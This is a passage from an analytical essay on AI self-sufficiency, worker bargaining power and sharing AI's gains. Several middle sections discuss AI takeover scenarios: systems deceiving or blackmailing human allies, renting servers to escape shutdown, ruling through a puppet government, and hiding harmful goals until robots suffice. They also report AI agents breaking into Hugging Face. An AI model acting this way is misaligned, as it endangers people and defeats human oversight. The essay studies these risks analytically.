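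She uses "adequacy" to mean the point at which machines could just about produce something alone. She expects AI research to reach it within a couple of years, well before AI production, which covers chips, power stations and everything else AI runs on. AI would become self-sufficient at roughly the point when production reached adequacy.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She debated this in the magazine Asterisk with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI (Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, 2026). Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

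They disagree less about AI itself than these dates suggest. Cotra recalled Lee writing that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. Lee doubts that there would be enough good robots for it to operate.

Lee argues from machines he has reported on. Six years ago he went to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunches at four miles an hour, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The robots worked and the company has grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that maintenance took too much labour for a business with thin margins. He also recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that it proved very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%, which meant cutting failures by a factor of 100. Lee would allow another 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype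 as capable as a person to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots.

Cotra, by contrast, thinks that poor software was the main thing holding back self-driving cars, and that the same is probably true of humanoid robots now. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, supports this view in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder notes that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and that amputees farm and weld with two-fingered hooks that have no sense of touch. If people can do skilled work with such crude hardware, good enough control software should be able to do the same.

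Lee thinks robot hands are far behind human ones, especially at picking things up without crushing them. But he concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people had fitted machines with bigger knobs. His stronger point is about durability. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. Lee imagines that the robot's elbow motor wears out after one week, when it would have saved its owner only $5,040, about a sixth of its price. The robot would then be worth buying only if repairs were cheap.

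They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that skilled workers have but nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing.

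That is a good reason to think today's AI could not manage alone, but it is weaker evidence about what AI could do in 2036. Cotra forecasts that by then companies will have spent ten years training AI on exactly this work, because chip factories can't keep up with demand and automating them would be profitable. She also expects future systems to learn unfamiliar jobs by trial and error, though they would do them badly at first. Lee isn't sure that automation would be that profitable. He suspects that most routine work in the factories is already automated, and that people remain because machines break in unusual ways.

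### What robots do now

The number of humanoid robots is growing about as fast as Cotra's forecast needs. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026), from Hong Kong, relays a count by Counterpoint Research of more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, with over 50,000 expected for the year. If shipments then doubled every year, the total would reach about 100 million by the end of 2036 and a billion in 2040, supposing that none wore out. (The count includes robots on wheels, which Agibot's rival Unitree says are not humanoids.)

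Very few of these robots do the jobs in the table above. According to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), Counterpoint puts 33.6% of them in entertainment, 27% in research and data production, 19% in guiding visitors, 12.8% (about 2,800 robots) in manufacturing and 4.9% in logistics. A rival firm, Smart Analytics Global, counts more than 70% as "industrial and commercial", according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The two counts may not conflict if "commercial" includes performing and guiding visitors, since Counterpoint's shares for entertainment, guiding visitors, manufacturing and logistics also add up to about 70%.

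Most of the robots that factories buy are not humanoids. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, counted about 7,000 humanoids sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja*. Buyers used many of them to generate training data, and a carmaker usually tests fewer than ten. That year factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots, which brought the number in operation to 5 million (IFR, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*).

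Lee expects specialised robots to keep doing 95% or 99% of a job, while people bring them parts and fix them when they break. A factory run this way needs few workers but stops without them, so the 5 million robots are weak evidence that self-sufficiency is close. Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would change his mind, even if they weren't very good, because they could take over the last 1% of the work.

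Binder used the US government's tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate how quickly an economy with no human workers could reproduce itself. He found that its output could double about once a year. Getting there from today's economy would be slower. He estimates that even if AI able to do all human cognitive work arrived now, electricity generation would take about four years to double, and robot production would take a few years to reach tens of millions.

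Cotra's ten-year date therefore seems possible, but AI of that quality would probably have to arrive by the early 2030s to leave time for building. Lee's estimate of less than 10% within 20 years looks too low, because Lee also thinks the cognitive part might be ready in ten, which would leave another decade for the robots.

Binder also argues that growth would hardly slow if a few tasks still needed people. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. That may be right about growth, but production would still stop if the people died, because nobody could do those tasks. A huge industrial boom could therefore come years before self-sufficient AI.

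### Why a system might spare the people it needs

An essay from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, gives the clearest version of the safety argument.

1. The system has long-term goals and has to keep running to achieve them.
2. It can't keep running for long unless people maintain its power supply, its chips and the industries behind them.
3. Killing everyone would end that work.
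4. The system understands this and acts on it.
5. So it has a strong reason not to kill everyone until it can do the work itself.

According to the essay, the processors AI runs on last about five to seven years. Only a few companies can do each step of making new ones, and their engineers pass on much of the knowledge through apprenticeship. A system that killed everyone and planned to learn chipmaking afterwards would be relying on skills it had never tested to keep itself running.

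However, a system might need less than this suggests, at least for a while. If everyone died, homes and offices would need no electricity, and the system could use the fuel, spare parts and chips that people had left. If chips last six years on average and fail at a steady rate, about 19% would still work after ten years, and 4% after twenty. A system that could run on so few chips would have a long time to learn to make more. One reader similarly objected that the AI Impacts essay overlooked obvious partial solutions. But the system would still need enough robots from the start to keep the power on and fit the spare parts, and today it would have almost none.

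Dependence on human labour gives an AI system a reason for restraint only if the system judges its needs correctly. A system that overrated its ability to run a power grid might attack too early, and people would die even though the system soon failed as well.

Dependence on people also doesn't restrain a system that doesn't care about surviving. AI Impacts replies that a system without long-term goals would also have less reason to seek power or kill everyone. That seems right about killing as a means to power. But AI Impacts admits that some people commit murder-suicide, and an AI system might also do something that destroys both itself and others.

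A better reply doesn't depend on what the system wants. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and two colleagues studied whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he notes that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. An AI system trying to cause extinction would have to keep working against the survivors after society had collapsed, so the team lists the ability to operate without people among four things it would need. A system that failed along with the power grid might still kill almost everyone first, but it could not go on to kill the survivors, even if it didn't care about its own survival.

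### Using people instead of replacing them

An AI system that needs people alive could still take away their freedom. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, makes this point against Vermeer in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after Germany bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants. An occupier usually wants most of the population alive and working, and an AI system in control could keep people alive and working until it no longer needed them.

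Force may not be necessary. The Observatory suggests that an AI system could steal money and hire people. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes how AI systems might recruit human allies through deception, blackmail or genuine promises of better treatment later. The allies could rent servers and buy property where the systems would be safe from shutdown. Because the property would officially belong to people, the authorities might not recognise the danger.

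AI Impacts answers that a system would have to win over everyone in the world with the relevant skills, which is much harder than persuading a few chosen people. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. Lee thinks that AI could run a whole society by directing workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace those workers. Lee thinks this would also take tens of millions of people, because someone has to be on site when a machine fails, for example at a mine in Chile.

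An AI system that had quietly taken control of a company or a government could leave most of the workers it needed at their jobs without telling them. A technician at a power station, for example, already supplies AI companies by supplying everyone, and would go on doing so. If all these workers knew, the secret would not last. Suppose each person had a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of it staying secret for the year would be about 37% with 100 people and 0.004% with 1,000. But the system would need the knowing help of far fewer people than it depended on, and Cotra worries that once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people in all, a small group of coerced or willing helpers could be enough.

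Many serious harms would not endanger an AI system's supplies. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they did not threaten anyone's electricity supply. Even an attack that killed a million people would leave most power stations and chip factories running, unless it killed the people with the rarest skills.

AI systems today lack the skills to take over, so their physical dependence on people is not what prevents it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. None of these skills requires a robot that can repair a turbine, so AI might acquire them long before it could keep running without people.

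### When the need ends

Needing people can restrain an AI system only until robots can do their work. The usual reply is that people would see this coming. AI Impacts argues that it is much easier to notice an AI system learning to make chips or run a power grid than to tell whether it is lying about its goals. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* adds that other people would attack a conventional build-up of robots before it was complete. In the essay's scenario, an AI system secretly rules one country through a human puppet and builds its robots there in about a year. That seems far too short, since Binder thinks that just doubling electricity generation would take four years, even with heavy investment.

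However, people would have to recognise the build-up as a threat, and they will probably be doing the building themselves. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their own work once AI can do it, with a delay of at most a couple of years. A system with harmful goals could behave well in the meantime and let its owners pay for the robots, so it would only have to hide its goals. Governments could limit the robots, but Binder argues that the profits would move to whichever state or country allowed the robots.

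AI could also become self-sufficient with little warning, though this is less likely. Cotra thinks very intelligent systems might direct laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, which could sustain AI without millions of robots. Lee accepts that something like this may be possible but suspects it would take decades to develop.

Only a narrow version of the argument holds up. An AI system that has long-term goals and understands its own situation has a strong reason not to kill nearly everyone while it still needs large numbers of people in many places. Dependence also makes complete extinction harder to carry out, whatever the system's goals. But neither point rules out a takeover that leaves people at work, and both weaken as the number of people needed falls. Cotra's figure of tens of millions is only a guess, and she wants researchers to map the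 whole chain of AI production and track the number over time.

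## Whether being needed gives people power over AI

An AI system that needs people may have a reason to keep them alive, but that alone gives them no say in what AI companies build. Workers have a say if they can refuse to work and their refusal harms those companies. They may also have one indirectly, because a government that depends on taxing wages has a reason to serve the people who earn them. In both cases, workers lose power once machines can do their work.

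### What a refusal to work costs

A worker's bargaining position depends on who would lose more if the worker left:

employer's loss = loss per day × days needed to find a replacement

worker's loss = pay lost per day × days needed to find another job

The table shows this calculation for an annotator, a thousand annotators who leave together, and a senior researcher. The annotator's $11 a day is roughly the pay for a nine-hour shift at Sama's lowest salary. All the other numbers are invented.

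| Who leaves | Employer's loss | Workers' loss |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | $30 × 2 days = $60 | $11 × 60 days = $660 |
| 1,000 annotators together | $30,000 × 40 days = $1.2 million | $11,000 × 60 days = $660,000 |
| One senior researcher | $20,000 × 120 days = $2.4 million | $3,000 × 20 days = $60,000 |

An annotator who quits alone loses 11 times as much as the employer does, so a threat to leave is unlikely to get her a raise. When the researcher leaves, the laboratory loses 40 times as much as the researcher does, so it has good reason to pay more. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) points to technology companies that do their employees' laundry. The service is unlikely to raise revenue much, but it may stop someone from leaving for a competitor.

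When 1,000 annotators leave together, the employer needs longer to hire and train replacements, and loses almost twice as much as they do. This is the basic case for a union. But a client that can move the work to another supplier in ten days loses only $300,000, less than half what the workers lose. If a judge model can take over the next morning, the loss is close to zero, no matter how valuable the work is.

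Striking costs workers less than quitting, because they lose pay only for the days they stay out. This is true only if the employer can't fire them for striking, so their power also depends on the law.

### Unions and strikes among data workers

In May 2023, more than 150 people who had moderated posts or labelled data for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT met in Nairobi and voted to form a union. Sama had stopped doing moderation earlier that year, so its former moderators had no work left to withhold. The main gain for Nairobi's moderators since then came from the courts, which ruled that those Sama dismissed can sue Meta. The union did not stop Meta from leaving Sama in 2026.

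Google's raters, who check the answers of its AI products, could withhold their work but were easy to replace. Many worked for GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned contractor. According to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, GlobalLogic's full-time "super raters" at first earned $28 to $32 an hour, but the company later hired new people through other contractors for $18 to $22. Raters began to organise in late 2023, and about 60 had joined the union by early 2024.

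*Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) reports that the Alphabet Workers Union complained to the federal labour board in February 2025, alleging that Hitachi had stopped raters from discussing their pay and had fired one for starting such conversations. Later that year GlobalLogic dismissed a group of raters, which Outlook Business attributes to their demands for better pay and their attempt to unionise. Workers were still describing stagnant pay and growing insecurity, so the campaign seems to have won them little, and GlobalLogic had already found people who would work for about a third less.

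Contractors for YouTube Music in Austin also lost their jobs in 2024 after unionising. Their union accused Google and Cognizant, their direct employer, of retaliation, according to Fortune (2024). Such accusations are hard to prove, since a client can have many reasons for ending a contract.

Workers at Covalen in Dublin, which moderates content and does AI training work for Meta, went on strike several times in 2026. The company had announced 420 redundancies in November 2025. The Irish Times' *Striking workers at Covalen critical of ‘bargain basement’ consultation on redundancies* (2026) reports that the number had already fallen by the strike of 6 January, because about 100 people had moved to other jobs during the consultation. That strike therefore can't have caused the reduction.

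The strikers belonged to the Communications Workers' Union (CWU) and wanted Covalen to recognise the union and improve the redundancy terms. CWU (2026) said Covalen was offering only the legal minimum of two weeks' pay for each year of service plus one week, with pay capped at €600 a week. Someone with four years' service would get at most €5,400. Members struck again on 15 and 16 January, according to CWU's *Covalen workers to strike in Dublin over union recognition* (2026).

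In March Meta announced that it would use more AI and depend less on outside suppliers for moderation. A month later Covalen told staff that about 720 more jobs were at risk (RTÉ's *Strike action at outsourcing firm Covalen begins*). Eurofound links these cuts to Meta's plan. Covalen employed about 2,000 people at its Dublin base (the Irish Examiner's *Laid off workers at Meta contractor Covalen to mount strike action*). More than 300 of its workers belonged to the union, and over 100 voted to continue striking in May (The Journal). Late that month, members still in dispute with Covalen protested at Meta's Dublin headquarters (RTÉ's *Covalen workers protest at Meta's HQ in Dublin*).

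Covalen's staff were withholding work that their client was already planning to do without. That is probably the weakest position a striker can be in, and more data workers will be in it as judge models improve. The strikes drew publicity but had not won union recognition by the end of May.

### The letter from laboratory staff

Laboratories can't replace their senior researchers so easily. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier laboratories signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask for a slowdown now.

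The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* relays a count of 546 signatures from Anthropic (9.8% of the employees listed on LinkedIn), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google (1.9%). The share among researchers may well be higher, because LinkedIn's totals include sales and administrative staff. A copy of the list saved on 28 July in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows that 267 of 1,134 signatories were anonymous, so some people may have thought signing was risky.

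The signatories had less to fear than in most workplace disputes. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories did not threaten to stop work. Staff and management were asking the government for the same thing, so the letter is a poor test of whether staff can force a laboratory to do something it opposes.

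The Decoder points out that the signatories disagreed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive, while his colleague Dean Ball said he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, complained that the statement played down the danger. Mowshowitz defends the vague wording because it allowed people with such different views to sign.

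They didn't get quite what they had requested. On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. On 3 December the companies agreed with officials to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These measures may make AI development safer, but they don't give anyone a way to set its pace, and they don't involve other countries.

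According to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI came closer to the request in November, when it proposed using perplexity as a pacing measure. Perplexity is e raised to a model's average loss per token, so it falls as the model gets better at predicting text. Governments would need a measure of progress before they could agree on a limit, but perplexity leaves out the skills a model gains after pretraining.

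It is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face about two weeks earlier, which gave companies and officials other reasons to act. The government had also shown that it could hold models back. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks.

A joint refusal to work would test the power of laboratory staff much better. One researcher can't achieve much by leaving, because the strong position in the table comes partly from rival laboratories wanting to hire the same people. A researcher who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI hurts Anthropic but may speed up OpenAI. Staff at several companies would have to stop work at the same time to slow the whole field.

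A letter can help them get there by showing them how many others agree. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave this "common knowledge" as a reason for signing. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees made the same point in a separate letter about military AI, writing that the government's attempt to divide the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

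They may not have long to use this power. Suppose AI can do 90% of the work of the researcher in the table, so that a departure costs the laboratory only $2,000 a day. If it still takes 120 days to find a replacement, the laboratory loses $240,000, four times as much as the researcher. But if someone with less experience can take over the remaining tenth of the work in five days, the laboratory loses only $10,000. METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions alone suggests that senior researchers are still some way from being this easy to replace, but the signatories expect that to change.

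### Institutions that need people

Most people don't work for an AI company, so they can influence AI only through what they buy, what they believe and how they vote. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose this influence even if no AI system tries to take it from them. The title refers to humans losing influence as institutions stop needing their work.

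Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways people steer institutions. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is simply being necessary, since a state or company that can't function without people has to keep enough of them healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

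Their account of the economy begins with wages. About 60% of US output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. People can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and they have money to spend because somebody will pay for their own work. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages disappear, and companies produce for whoever still has money. A firm that insists on human decisions may lose out to one that doesn't. Eventually, automated companies could trade mostly with each other.

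Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could stay well off without wages, for example by owning shares in AI companies or receiving payments from the state, but argue that they could still lose influence. Suppose a family's savings grow by 5% a year while total wealth grows by 30%. After ten years the family is 63% richer, but its share of all wealth has fallen by 88%, and it can buy a correspondingly smaller share of what the economy can produce. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution even though they started out very rich.

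That example is weaker than it looks, because the aristocrats owned land while the fastest growth was in industry. A family that instead owned a small part of every company would keep its share as long as it reinvested the returns. The harder problem is that many people own almost nothing beyond their ability to work. Owners also need courts and police to protect their property, so the argument from capital depends on whether the state continues to provide them.

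States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this is partly why states built schools and extended political rights. They mention South Korea and Taiwan, where investment in education helped lead to democracy after about two generations. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. If most tax revenue came from AI and AI ran the police, a government would have less to lose by ignoring its citizens.

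People could still vote, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that politicians might increasingly let AI systems advise them and draft and interpret laws, until voters could hardly follow what the government was doing. The government would also lose less by taking rights away. It is very uncertain whether votes can protect people the state doesn't otherwise need. Pensioners do little paid work, and democracies spend heavily on them, at least partly because they vote. But they live among workers who expect to retire one day, so their case doesn't show what would happen in a country where hardly anyone worked.

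Culture has depended on people in a similar way, because ideas needed human minds to survive. An idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write, select and pass on ideas too. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about it online, their posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. People did much of the spreading, so the example is only slight evidence that harmful ideas could thrive without people.

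Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions may not correct each other, because their influence on each other can also be harmful. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to sway lawmakers and public attitudes. The state could tax AI companies and share out the money, but if most people lived on state payments, the government would have more power over them just when it needed them less.

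Kulveit and colleagues think the overall result could be bad even if every AI system did what its user wanted. This is a reply to the objection that matters most for alignment, which is that people could keep control if every system did so. One company's system might cut costs, a rival's might do the same to keep up, and a ministry's might make policing more efficient. Every system would have followed its instructions, but together they could produce a society that few people wanted.

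So aligning each system may not be enough, but people would not necessarily be helpless. Citizens could ask their own AI systems to warn them and help them organise, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests. Nobody has tried such delegates on a large scale, and they might fail if governments and large companies had much better ones, or if the people they represented could not agree.

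### The comparison with oil states

The strongest historical parallel is with rentier states, countries that live on income from oil or minerals instead of taxing their people. Many have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to cause an "intelligence curse" in the same way, because governments and companies that get their income from AI would no longer get a return from schools and decent wages.

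They expect it to be worse than the resource curse in two ways. Oil runs out, so a sensible ruler has a reason to prepare for when the country will live on its people's work again. An oil state also needs people to run its wells, ministries and army, but AI with good robots might replace them too.

However, the evidence in *The Intelligence Curse* doesn't support a simple rule that resource income makes governments neglect their people. Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo get similar shares of their state revenue from resources, about 30% from oil in Norway and about a third from mining in the Congo. Yet Norway has saved more than $300,000 per citizen, while nearly three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

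Drago and Laine credit Norway's institutions, which were strong before it found oil. They cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much. The objection is fair, although a study of many countries is better evidence than a comparison of two.

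Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a closer match. Both were very poor in the early 1970s, each had the same autocrat for decades afterwards, and both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014. Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, report that child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births between 1971 and 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. To explain the difference, they argue that some rulers build welfare states because they fear revolt.

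On this account, people who aren't economically necessary can still win concessions from a ruler if they are dangerous enough. Drago and Laine doubt that this would last once governments had AI surveillance and cheap armed drones, and they note that a ruler who gave in could turn to repression later. That seems plausible for dictatorships. The evidence on oil is more encouraging for democracies than the term "resource curse" suggests.

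But no oil state tests the central premise, because every country has needed at least some of its people. Norway still gets about 70% of its state revenue from sources other than oil, and it needs its citizens as nurses, engineers and soldiers. Nobody knows whether its institutions would serve people as well if the state didn't need any of them.

Other premises are untested. Both arguments assume that AI will take over nearly all human work, including the physical work that still keeps power stations and chip factories running. Partial automation might give the remaining workers more power if few others could do their jobs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. Mass unemployment could interrupt it by cutting demand for what companies sell, or by leading voters to restrict AI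 while their votes still counted. The LessWrong reader objected that AI able to do every job might be dangerous enough to cause a sudden catastrophe before a slow decline had run its course.

Researchers can check some of this as it happens. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national output and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Drago and Laine suggest tracking where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes brought in 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, and a rise towards the shares that oil states get from oil would be a warning sign. To test the theory itself, researchers would also have to check whether governments whose revenue had shifted this way later spent less on schools and hospitals than similar governments that still relied on taxing wages.

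## Proposals for sharing AI's gains with workers and the public

If people are likely to lose bargaining power as AI takes over their work, they have a reason to secure a share of AI's gains while companies and governments still need them. Proposals for doing this fall into four groups.

| Family | Who pays | Who receives | What sets the sum | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for data | AI developers | People whose writing, pictures or clicks trained a model | A price per item, a licence fee or a flat dividend | Developers, or a body that bargains for contributors |
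| Shares for workers | Developers, their suppliers and other employers | Data workers, or staff whose jobs machines take over | A contract or union agreement | Employers and unions |
| Taxes | AI companies, their customers or owners of capital | Whomever the legislature chooses | A rate in law | The legislature |
| Public ownership | Shareholders, or taxpayers who buy the shares | Residents of one country, or everyone | The companies' value and what they pay out | Fund managers and the legislature |

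By late 2026 very few of these proposals were in force. The US government had announced 43 deals for shares or rights to shares, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, but none with OpenAI or Anthropic. Britain had launched a £500 million fund to invest in AI start-ups, which the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) lists among existing government investments. AI companies had pledged money and computing power to American researchers. The proposed federal taxes on AI and a fund that would pay every American existed only as drafts and bills.

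### Payment for data

AI companies never paid most of the people whose text trained today's models. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) objects to companies treating users' data as capital that the companies created by watching people. It argues that they should treat the data at least partly as labour, which would give users a share of the proceeds and a reason to supply better data. The plain-language version, published by Brookings, gives examples of how people produce data, such as tagging a friend in a photograph, asking Alexa to skip a song and reviewing a barbershop. The large companies that acquire most data benefit from getting it free, so Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues think change may take competition, regulation or a "data labor movement".

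Working out what one person's data is worth is much harder than counting hours. Removing the data, retraining the model and measuring how much worse it gets can undervalue information that also appears elsewhere. Suppose two websites carry the same bus timetable, and a model can answer questions about the buses if it was trained on either one. Removing one site changes nothing, so this method values each at zero, even though the model couldn't answer those questions if both were removed.

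The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains from joint work, avoids this problem. It adds contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the average improvement they bring. Each bus site comes first in half the orders, so each gets half the credit. But an exact calculation needs a trained model for every combination of contributors. Fifty websites would require 2^50 training runs, which is more than a quadrillion. Researchers have approximations that need far less computation, but most people's individual effect on a model is probably too small to distinguish from the random variation between training runs.

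Paying by length would be simpler. Suppose a developer set aside 10% of $70 billion in annual revenue for the writers of ten trillion tokens. Each writer would get $0.0007 per token a year, which comes to about $93 for a 100,000-word novel and about $9 for 10,000 words of forum posts. Spam would earn as much as a medical textbook of the same length, and people would have a reason to fill the web with machine-written text.

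A data dividend avoids the measurement problem by paying everyone the same. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, suggested one in 2019, but the state never enacted it. However, a payment that doesn't depend on anyone's data is hard to distinguish from an ordinary tax that funds equal payments.

Collective licensing is more practical for people who own copyright. A collecting society negotiates one fee on behalf of thousands of authors and divides it by an agreed rule, as music societies have long done with radio stations. Stim, the Swedish music society, launched a licence for AI training in 2025. A society can threaten to withhold its whole catalogue, which an AI company would notice far more than the loss of one song, but the threat only works if the law requires the company to get permission for training.

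US law is unsettled on whether AI developers must pay to train on copyrighted work. A federal judge ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that its library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion for nearly half a million pirated books, or about $3,000 each. The settlement shows that a developer can afford substantial payments to identifiable authors. However, Anthropic was paying for piracy, and authors whose books it had bought second-hand got nothing. Forum users are in a weaker position still, because Reddit licenses their posts to AI companies and keeps the money.

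### Shares for workers

An annotator's work is easier to attribute, because the platform already records who did each task. Karya, an Indian nonprofit that produces language data, pays its workers again when it resells the data they made. This works when many customers want the same dataset. A frontier laboratory usually buys its data outright and mixes it with other data, so a royalty would have to come from the finished model's revenue. Someone would then have to decide how much of that revenue to credit to each dataset, and whether payments should continue when a newer model replaces the one the workers helped train.

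Giving workers equity would avoid that calculation. Investors value Mercor at $20 billion, and it was paying contractors at a rate of roughly $820 million a year in early 2026. If it gave them a tenth of the company in proportion to their pay, each would receive shares worth about 2.4 times what they earned in a year. If it divided the same tenth equally among the five million experts it claims to have, each would get $400 in shares. Shares can also become worthless, as any given to Sama's workers probably would be now that the company is in liquidation.

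AI labs already pay their own researchers partly in shares, because rivals would otherwise hire them. A supplier that can replace its annotators in two days is under no similar pressure to offer them shares, so a law or a large client would have to require it.

Workers can also bargain for a share of the gains from automation. In 1960 the dockworkers' union on the American west coast agreed to let employers bring in labour-saving machinery. In return, the employers promised not to lay off registered dockworkers and paid about $29 million over five and a half years towards early retirement and guaranteed earnings. The union got these terms because it could close the ports. The agreement did much less for people who would have become dockworkers later, because it protected existing workers rather than the jobs themselves.

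According to The Decoder, OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper recommends a gentler version, with pilot programmes for a four-day week at no loss of pay. Someone who goes from 40 hours to 32 on the same weekly pay gets a 25% rise per hour, which the employer can afford if AI makes each hour 25% more productive. But without a union or a law behind it, a pilot programme still lets the employer keep everyone on five days and sell more, or dismiss a fifth of the staff.

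### Taxing AI

Rich countries raise most of their revenue by taxing labour income, and a smaller share by taxing consumption. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that if machines could do virtually all economically valuable work, both tax bases could shrink just when people most need redistribution.

They divide the change into two stages. In the first, AI displaces workers, but people still do most of the consuming, so a government could rely mainly on consumption taxes. Today these taxes discourage work because they reduce what a wage will buy. If few people work anyway, that effect mostly disappears, and the government has more freedom to tax some goods at higher rates than others.

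In the second stage, autonomous AI systems produce most of what the economy makes and consume a growing share of it, for instance by building more data centres. Human consumption is then too small a tax base, so governments would have to tax the systems themselves. Korinek and Lockwood treat setting this tax as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to catch each year. The best rate depends on how much people discount the future.

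Suppose the AI systems hold resources worth 100, which grow by 10% a year. A tax that takes all the growth brings in 10 every year. A tax that takes half of it brings in 5 in the first year, but the remaining resources keep growing, and from the sixteenth year it brings in more than 10 a year. Its total revenue overtakes that of the higher tax in the twenty-seventh year. People who need the money now would prefer the higher rate. So would people who doubt that the government will still be sharing the proceeds with them in 27 years, which is the worry behind most of these proposals.

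In *The future of tax policy* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood advise governments, for now, to distinguish final AI services from productive investment. A chatbot that someone uses for fun is a final service. If a drug company uses the same chatbot for research, a tax on it raises the cost of finding drugs, and later taxes on the drugs are added to that.

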